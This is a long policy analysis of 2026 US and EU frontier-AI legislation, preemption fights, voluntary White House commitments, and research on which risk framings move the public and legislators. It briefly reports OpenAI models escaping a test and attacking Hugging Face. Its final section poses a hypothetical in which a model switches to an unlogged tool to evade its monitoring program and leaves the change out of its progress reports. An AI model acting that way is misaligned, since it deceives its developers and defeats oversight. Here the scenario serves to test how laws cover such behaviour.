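The Great American AI Act closely follows California's SB 53. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They would have to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million per day, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation.

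The draft's audits also go further than those in Illinois. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has kept its promises. Under the federal draft, auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would also judge whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

A bad audit would still not stop a release, so the blog post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* calls the draft a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill, though it considers visibility a clear improvement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

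Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which added some control. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the commerce secretary could restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

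The bill came out in the same week as the news that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin calling the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The escape probably didn't lead to the emergency power, because the sponsors' summary of 21 July already included it. The bill went to two House committees, and *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) still listed it as pending in early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 had reached the House floor.

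Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a stricter proposal. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that it would have given developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could have asked developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, subject to court challenge.

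The duty of care combined the catastrophic-risk framing with an idea from product safety, that a maker must design its product to avoid foreseeable harm. It also revived the open-ended standard that California and Colorado had abandoned. Under this duty, a developer could not defend a careless release just by citing its own framework.

Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell described the danger differently. Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, spoke of "biological or nuclear threats". Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, added cyberattacks and wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the models. In their statements, neither senator mentioned AI escaping human control, although reports of AI agents hacking outside systems had helped start the talks.

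At the end of September, Cruz and his Democratic partner, Amy Klobuchar, told Everett and Gold that there would be no committee action before the elections (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said any later action would have to come in the "lame duck", the weeks between the elections and the new Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

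On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The other proposals let companies keep building more capable models if they take precautions. Sanders treats the goal of building superintelligence as the danger, and has since also called for a pause on advanced AI (Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026)). In 2023 Blumenthal had considered even a pause unrealistic.

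In October Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft bill. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI that had gone beyond human control.

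These are essentially the numbers in California's SB 53, where the definition determines what a developer must assess and disclose. Anthropic's draft would use them to determine when officials may stop a release, which is a much stronger remedy. The threshold is high for that use. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so to block a release because of it, officials would have had to argue that it revealed a much larger and imminent threat.

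### Preemption and the choice of regulator

Political scientists call an institution with authority over an issue a venue, and groups that lose in one venue often try another. State legislatures have been the main American venue for both the rights framing and the catastrophic-risk framing. Preemption would move some of their authority to Congress, where different committees, lobbyists and majorities would shape which dangers the law addresses. The advocacy coalition framework treats beliefs about who should govern as part of a coalition's policy core, which rarely changes, so a dispute over preemption is harder to settle than one over a reporting deadline.

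States can add stricter duties if a federal law sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. If the Great American AI Act displaced New York's law, developers would have 15 days to report most incidents under the federal limit.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint dated two days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft, argued for a ceiling. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises the plan as "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then stop the states from regulating in this field. The duties based on the catastrophic-risk framing would remain, but its supporters could no longer turn to the state legislatures that had enacted them, so California could not restore the rules if Congress later weakened them.

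Free-market advocates of a ceiling argue that different state rules impose costs without adding much safety. In the Cato Institute article *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only as a "unifying, preemptive statute". This argument was stronger before three states adopted nearly the same template for frontier models. Only a few real differences remain, such as the Illinois audit.

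The June draft took a middle course. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. It would have left in place state laws on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment, general laws, and ordinary lawsuits for damages. The frontier laws were the obvious target, but the line between development and deployment is blurred. California requires a transparency report when a developer releases a model, and a court might regard that as a rule about deployment.

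The consumer group Public Citizen condemned the draft in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). A further objection, from the rights framing, is that the federal drafts address catastrophe but leave out discrimination. The 269-page Great American AI Act has provisions on fraud, layoffs, school curricula and the liquid cooling of data centres, but its section-by-section summary lists nothing on discrimination by AI systems.

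The reply is that Congress would leave those harms to the states, which is largely correct based on the draft's text. The Colorado lender could still have to explain why its credit-scoring program rejected an applicant, because the lender uses a model and does not develop one. The applicant could also still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

It is less reassuring in practice because some discrimination originates in the training data, and a state that required developers to test for it before release would be regulating development. The draft would have blocked such a rule without a federal replacement. The state protections it left intact are also fairly weak, since Colorado has repealed its duty to prevent discrimination and Texas requires proof of intent. Federal legislation that addressed only catastrophic risk would not strengthen those protections, although preemption did not cause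 their weakness.

The FRONTIER Act addressed part of the objection. Its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases, which collects congressional press statements. The bill would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models. That wording does not appear to cover a state rule on biased training data. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent auditing of AI, welcomed the narrower clause but still wanted improvements.

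The dispute over state authority also brought together groups that worry about different dangers. On 16 September, at least 18 organisations sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included AI-safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and federal minimum requirements that states could exceed.

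The letter describes catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks and says that companies have released products that endanger users. It says protections for children who use chatbots deserve attention, but it does not mention discrimination. Consumer groups could sign because the states would keep their power to act on other harms. The alliance resembles the one in Brussels in 2023, which broke up once the drafters of the code had to choose which risks every developer must assess. American groups have not yet faced that choice at the federal level.

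### What the White House has asked of developers

While Congress was negotiating, the administration turned to voluntary arrangements. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models. The Daily Signal reports that, under the order, the government asks some companies for 30 days to examine a model before release. The reviews are voluntary (Roll Call, 2026), so the order instructs federal agencies but creates no duty for developers.

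On 29 September several companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The Biden White House had obtained similar commitments on safety testing from leading developers in 2023.

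In December the administration set deadlines for the new commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors will start work before they exist.

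The accord could still produce audits sooner than any statute, since Illinois does not require one until January 2028. Refusing an audit will then break the law in Illinois, but under the accord it would only break a voluntary commitment. A signatory that falsely told the public it had been audited might face a deception claim under consumer-protection law, but only for the false statement, not for the missing audit.

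The administration may have more control in practice than these documents suggest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring official approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A company that has federal contracts, or that expects to need the government's goodwill, may find a voluntary review hard to refuse.

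When officials restrict models informally, the public cannot easily tell which models they held back or why, and developers have no order to challenge in court. The original FRONTIER Act would have addressed this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have limited the president's discretion as well as the developers'.

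None of the current federal arrangements meets the first of the five tests of a lasting law. The reporting requirement in Biden's order was the only federal measure discussed here that bound frontier developers, and Trump ended it by executive order.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The texts published in December are therefore mostly opening positions for the next session.

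Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier models: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws. Eighteen months earlier, Republicans in Congress had been trying to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

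The bills differ in how much they leave to the companies. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release but, like the FRONTIER Act, relies on independent organisations to examine the models. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use. This testing would cover models that do damage before they reach the market, which are a gap in European law.

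The SAFE AI Act also goes furthest in the dangers it addresses. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. It could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Such a rule would have given Hugging Face, for example, a clearer claim against OpenAI. None of these provisions directly addresses biased recruitment tools, so the rights framing is still absent from the leading federal bills on frontier models.

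Under the advocacy coalition framework, the elections are an external shock that gives formal authority to different people. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, so her plan for federal testing matters more than it did when she published it in October (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). The day she published it, a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. That approach could also help people whose injuries fall far short of a catastrophe.

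The new majorities will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. Preemption may return when they seek those votes, because it is the concession that Republicans and developers have sought most consistently. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and Celeste Maloy of Utah is its only Republican. Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revised bill, although she says they are still talking.

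Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary would gain emergency powers almost immediately. Even if a quick agreement let Trump sign it in March 2027, developers would not have to comply with most of it until September 2028.

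## Which framings move the public and legislators

In research on campaign messages, those about human extinction are among the least effective at getting people to act. This makes it doubtful that voters' fear produced the federal AI bills of 2026, even though most of those bills address catastrophic risk and most Americans tell pollsters they fear what AI could do to humanity.

### Two tests of campaign messages

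The Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, wanted to know why so many people support stricter AI rules but so few campaign for them. In its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab proposed to split survey samples into groups, show them messages about different harms, and measure what people were then willing to do.

The lab ran a randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, having registered its plan in advance. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, gives some of the scores for willingness to act:

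| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The score of 14 appears to be relative to a top harm set at 100, so it does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. By the end of the trial, over a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, but this overall figure does not show which harm led them to sign. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act if the harm was happening now or threatened someone they felt responsible for.

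Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, instead asked 1,063 people in the United States to compare messages. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, selected at random, and picked the most and least compelling. On average, they saw each message three or four times. Forcing a choice stops people from rating everything as important, a common problem with ordinary rating scales.

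Jobs was the top theme. Children also did well, and the three messages about children performed similarly. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The two tests gave similar results for extinction but not for jobs. Jobs ranked first in the American test, but in the British test they scored little more than half as much as environmental damage. The American researchers had not included environmental damage, and a theme's rank depends partly on which other themes are tested.

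### What the tests miss

Some message must come last in a forced ranking, so the ranking can show that a message about children beats one about extinction, but not how many people either would move. The American respondents also took no action, and the focus groups are a reason to doubt that they would have. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The top-ranked theme might therefore prompt few people to call a legislator.

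Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could write about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, pulled down the mental-health average. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the wording, but better-written messages about existential risk might have scored higher.

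Neither test closely matches the three framings of AI risk. US states' catastrophic-risk laws cover weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control. The American theme closest to most of these was weapons of mass destruction, which did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the word "extinction" than against the whole catastrophic-risk framing. The theme closest to the rights framing was inequality, which did badly except among people aged 25 to 34, but a message about inequality differs from one about a biased program that rejects a job applicant.

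The people reporting these results also have a stake in them. Trippenbach and two co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation and a campaign agency, and the fourth author works for a think tank. The LessWrong post argues for campaigns about concrete harms, and it is sometimes careless with research. It credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that extinction leaves no hero or victim to root for, but their point was that people engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own experience.

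The post's comparison with real campaigns is also skewed in favour of its argument. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. In the same period, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march, and the Pennsylvania residents had a specific planning decision to defeat, while extinction campaigners can seldom offer supporters such a definite goal.

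### How people can be worried and do nothing

By autumn 2026, polls showed widespread concern about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, from October, found that 64 percent of US adults held that view and only 8 percent thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

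Many Americans were worried before that year's incidents and warnings. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults, conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025, the same month as the American message test. In the survey, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent that it would become too advanced for humans to control. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful.

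One explanation is that a poll question brings up a danger people seldom think about otherwise. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9 percent of British adults would name AI, against 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Political scientists call the importance people give an issue compared with others its salience. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (November 2026), Wiblin thought salience was still missing, because large majorities considered AI's progress dangerously fast but did not yet see the issue as extremely important.

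People may also mean less by "likely" than the word suggests. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, who thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources. Yet the median American estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause this century was 5 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a majority who think AI will probably destroy humanity. Some of that majority may have had a later century in mind, but others were probably expressing unease rather than making a forecast. Someone who feels uneasy about AI but puts the risk at a few percent has no strong reason to spend a weekend protesting.

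Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People push away reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. Research on other subjects supports each explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for AI. The third is the most convincing because it also fits the public interest in chatbots and suicide. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 open letters and the Bletchley Park summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

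It is less clear whether fear of losing control of AI has grown. Trippenbach and colleagues report steady concern at around 60 percent, while the LessWrong post says it fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Both cite the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey, so they may be using different questions, or one may have misread it.

Both message tests also took place before the summer and autumn of 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning. A message about an attack that has already happened might do better than the ones researchers tested, because it is less abstract than a forecast. British opinion seems to have moved slowly until these events. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that the share of adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose only from 48 to 52 percent between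 October 2023 and June 2026. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings like Coxon's in September.

### What engages legislators

A message that doesn't move voters may still work on legislators, who deal with policy for a living. According to the LessWrong post, the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Parliamentarians risk little by declaring support, but ControlAI still achieved more for its effort than PauseAI did with its march.

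In a field experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed US state legislators about AI policy, sending some a story and others expert information. The stories engaged legislators about as well as the expert information did, even though AI is a technical subject. However, the experiment measured responses to an email and didn't test whether either approach changed votes on a bill.

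Party loyalty can matter more than any message. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) identifies four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one: how legislators define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy field they attach the issue to. The paper combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022.

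In those years, AI was not associated with either party. Sponsors could practise what Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping", placing an issue in whichever policy field has the most favourable politics. For example, the sponsor of a bill on CV-screening software could present it as a civil-rights measure, where the parties have long-standing positions, or as a rule about testing software, where they mostly don't. Agreement became harder as legislators tied AI to subjects already associated with one party, lobbyists became better organised, and bills went beyond study groups to stronger regulation.

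This may have made the rights framing more partisan than the catastrophic-risk framing in the United States. The parties have long fought over discrimination, and Trump's 2025 order on state AI laws singled out Colorado's discrimination rules. Few voters or politicians had a partisan position on models that escape from tests, and the Illinois House passed its catastrophic-risk bill unanimously. Jacobson and colleagues' framework suggests this explanation, but they did not test it. Their survey also predates ChatGPT's release, only about 2 percent of the legislators they contacted replied, and they studied only laws that passed.

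Voting records give some support to the idea that AI is becoming partisan. An analysis of state legislation by Parinandi and others, summarised by Jacobson and colleagues, found that legislators' party and ideology played a growing role in how they voted, with partisan divisions over consumer protection. Economic conditions such as unemployment and inflation helped explain which states adopted AI laws, but one-party control of a state's government did not seem to.

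### What parliaments say about AI and work

Jobs are the one theme with comparable evidence from parliaments. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for AI-related terms in many languages, then used a language model to pick out the speeches that connected AI with work and classify the threats, opportunities and remedies in them. The model's relevance classifications matched a human coder's for 97.8 percent of the 538 speeches in the main check.

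Job losses and insecure incomes made up 53.1 percent of the talk about threats. Chueri and Törnberg had limited their sample to AI and work, so this figure does not show that legislators fear unemployment more than discrimination or catastrophe. It also comes from an exploratory sorting of topics, which they did not validate the way they validated their main categories.

What the speakers wanted to do about AI is more revealing:

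| Response | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Support for adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as income support | 2.3% |

Fear of job losses did not lead most parties to demand restrictions. Radical-left parties mainly wanted regulation, and greens were evenly split between regulation and support for adoption. Social democrats saw threats and opportunities about equally often but still leaned towards adoption. Radical-right parties sounded much like conservatives, although earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for the radical right. Governing parties were keener on adoption than opposition parties.

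Copyright and protection for the media and creative workers made up the largest share of the talk of regulation, at 36.1 percent. Safeguards against job loss came second, at 27.2 percent. The supervision of workers by algorithms, which is closest to the rights framing, came last at 13 percent. Chueri and Törnberg point out that speeches are not laws, and AI and work took up less than 1 percent of parliamentary speech even in 2026. Still, if a campaign mobilises people over jobs, their representatives may respond by subsidising AI companies.

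### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object instead that the extinction message works too well and draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. This objection returned after the warnings of September 2026. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the prospect of AI destroying humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that promises of growth are not enough for a public that pays for AI while its makers call it an existential danger.

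*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 philosophical analysis, splits the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk feeds hype, lets technology executives dominate the debate, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, the paper examines whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

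Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth than fear of extinction, and it probably increased both the investment and the fear. The paper adds that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, but usually by playing down the danger.

The paper's evidence on what companies talk about is weaker. It mentions that Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company could do both and still prefer to discuss the distant future with politicians. Better evidence comes from California in 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a bill on catastrophic risk. Their opposition counts against the claim that the industry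 invented the danger for its own benefit.

The paper's answer on legislation is out of date. It relied on Governor Newsom's decisions in 2024 to sign laws against deepfakes and veto the catastrophic-risk bill. Since then he has signed a catastrophic-risk law, two other states have copied it, and the leading federal bills on frontier models leave out discrimination. Politicians are now clearly writing laws about catastrophe, but it is much less clear that this has weakened the rights framing, since the opponents of Colorado's discrimination law talked mainly about compliance costs and innovation.

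The second premise depends on attention being limited, so that concern about one danger reduces concern about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments that showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, as the LessWrong post also reports, so the distraction argument fails at least for public concern.

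The philosophical paper is slightly more cautious and accepts that there may be some trade-offs. For example, fear of present harms might lead developers to clean biased data, while fear of catastrophe might lead them to work on something else. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the paper's premises themselves.

### Public attention and legislative time

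Although people can worry about two things at once, legislators have limited staff and little hearing time before deadlines, and they trade provisions to win votes. The critics' best argument is therefore about legislative time, which neither the experiments nor the philosophical paper measured. To test it, researchers would have to compare hearings, amendments and staff time before and after catastrophic risk reached a legislature's agenda, preferably across many states.

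The evidence that other AI risks crowd out discrimination is suggestive but mixed. The first five witness lists for the US Senate's early hearings on AI oversight included nobody from a civil-rights organisation. The drafters of the EU's code of practice made a trade-off when they kept loss of control on the mandatory list of risks and took discrimination off it. But the Great American AI Act covered so many other subjects that its sponsors can hardly have left out discrimination for lack of space. Colorado's legislature spent parts of three years on its discrimination law and still repealed the main duty, and more time would not have changed the governor's mind.

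### What mobilises people and what becomes law

Environmental damage, the harm that moved people most in the British trial, belongs to none of the three framings. It is also the subject of the largest popular movement connected with AI. According to the LessWrong post, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states are organising against data centres, and they blocked or delayed $130 billion of construction in the first quarter of 2026. These groups win planning decisions, which protect a town's water supply but don't require anyone to test a model for bias or for the ability to evade shutdown.

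Catastrophic-risk laws passed with much less public pressure. Experts proposed workable duties, a small number of companies came to accept them, and governors signed the bills. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that may explain this, finding that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public gives an issue low priority. A framing can then succeed with a few well-placed supporters. These conditions also help the companies, which may be one reason the duties stayed close to what the leading developers were already doing.

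Public feeling and legislation coincide most clearly on protecting children. California has passed the first US state law on companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, and Britain has extended its Online Safety Act to cover AI chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues hope this pressure will lead to testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which could also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that it could lead only to age limits and parental controls. The LessWrong post likewise calls this overlap its least proven claim. So far, the message tests have asked people what would make them act against a particular harm. Nobody has tested whether a parent who signs a petition about chatbots will later support an audit of a frontier model.

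## How loss of control is written into law

California, New York and Illinois all have laws that mention a frontier model evading its developer's control, but the developer may not have to tell the state if this happens and nobody is hurt. The developer's obligations depend largely on which part of the law mentions the danger. Recitals and findings explain why legislators acted, and definitions set out what terms mean, but only a reporting trigger or a duty requires a company to act.

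### What the texts say

*Recital 110* of the EU AI Act, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It adds that systemic risks can arise at any point in a model's life and depend partly on the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Courts can use recitals to interpret the Act, but recitals impose no duties, and the binding definition of systemic risk does not mention control.

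The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must repeat their assessments and safeguards until every risk they have identified is acceptable.

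American legislators mostly work from one template. California's SB 53, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), lists loss of control in its findings. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades control, but only if this could contribute to a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law therefore treats loss of control as one possible cause of a mass disaster, not as a harm in itself.

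The current version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's statute copy that definition almost word for word. New York's legislature first passed a different text of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2025) but replaced it before it took effect. At the federal level, the U.S. House of Representatives' June discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and July's FRONTIER Act (LegiScan) adapt the same template.

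| Text | Recital or finding | Definition | Reporting trigger | Duty to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Unintended issues of control" | Systemic risk, which does not mention control | Serious incidents, defined mainly by harm | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| EU code of practice | – | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Serious incidents, including a model copying out its own weights | Always assess; continue only if the risk is acceptable |
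| California | "Loss of control", beside hacking and biological attacks | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if mass harm could follow | Loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", or deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a framework that covers models circumventing oversight |
| New York, current law | The matching sentence omits it | As in California | As in California | As in California |
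| Illinois | None | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit |
| New York, first version | None | Critical harm, which does not mention control | A model acting "other than at the request of a user", or failed controls, if this shows a higher risk of critical harm | No deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| June federal draft | None | Close to California's | "Loss of control of such model", or failed safeguards | A framework as in California, which licensed auditors assess |
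| FRONTIER Act | None | Close to California's | "Loss of control of such model", or deception as in California | A published framework, outside assessors for the largest developers, and emergency orders |

The biggest differences are in the reporting triggers. A California State Senate press release about SB 53 gives "loss of model control" as an example of an incident that developers must report, but omits the statute's condition that someone must have died or been injured.

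Both federal texts drop the requirement of actual harm, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft left out deception by a model. The FRONTIER Act restored the deception clause but removed the trigger for failed safeguards, so neither text covers both.

None of the American texts defines "loss of control". The phrase could cover only cases where developers can no longer direct, correct or shut down a model, or it could cover any case where a model gets around a restriction. The vagueness matters less in the state laws because their injury condition already excludes most cases. In the federal texts, the phrase alone determines whether a company has to file a report.

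### A model that hides from its monitors

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model to write software for its own engineers. A monitoring program records the commands the model runs. The model finds that the program does not record commands sent through one old tool. It switches to that tool and does not mention the change in its progress reports. An engineer notices two weeks later. The software works, staff can still shut the model down, and nobody has been harmed.

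| Text | Must the developer assess this kind of behaviour? | Must it report the event? | Can anyone order it to stop using the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Disputed if the model is never sold in the EU | Probably not | Probably not |
| California | Yes | Only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No |
| New York, current law | Yes, from January 2027 | As in California | No |
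| Illinois | Yes, from January 2028 | As in California | No |
| New York, first version | Yes | Probably, within 72 hours | A court, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| June federal draft | Yes | Yes, within 15 days | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for large developers | Probably, within 72 hours | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act applies to this developer. The Act's article on scope covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, which this developer has not done. Under Recital 97, some models that companies use only for internal processes are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital cannot extend an article, however, and lawyers already disagree with the Commission's view that the duties start with a model's main training run.

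Even if the duties apply, the developer probably has nothing to report. The code treats a model copying its own weights out of the company as a serious cybersecurity breach, but this model never left the company. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that signatories send the AI Office their safety report before placing a model on the market, and an internal model may never be placed on the market. The AI Office's power to recall a model would not help much either, because a recall withdraws the model from customers but leaves the developer's own copy running. Signatories have promised to stop using a model whose risk is unacceptable, but each one judges for itself whether the risk is unacceptable.

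California's law covers internal use more clearly. Developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never learn about the monitoring gap.

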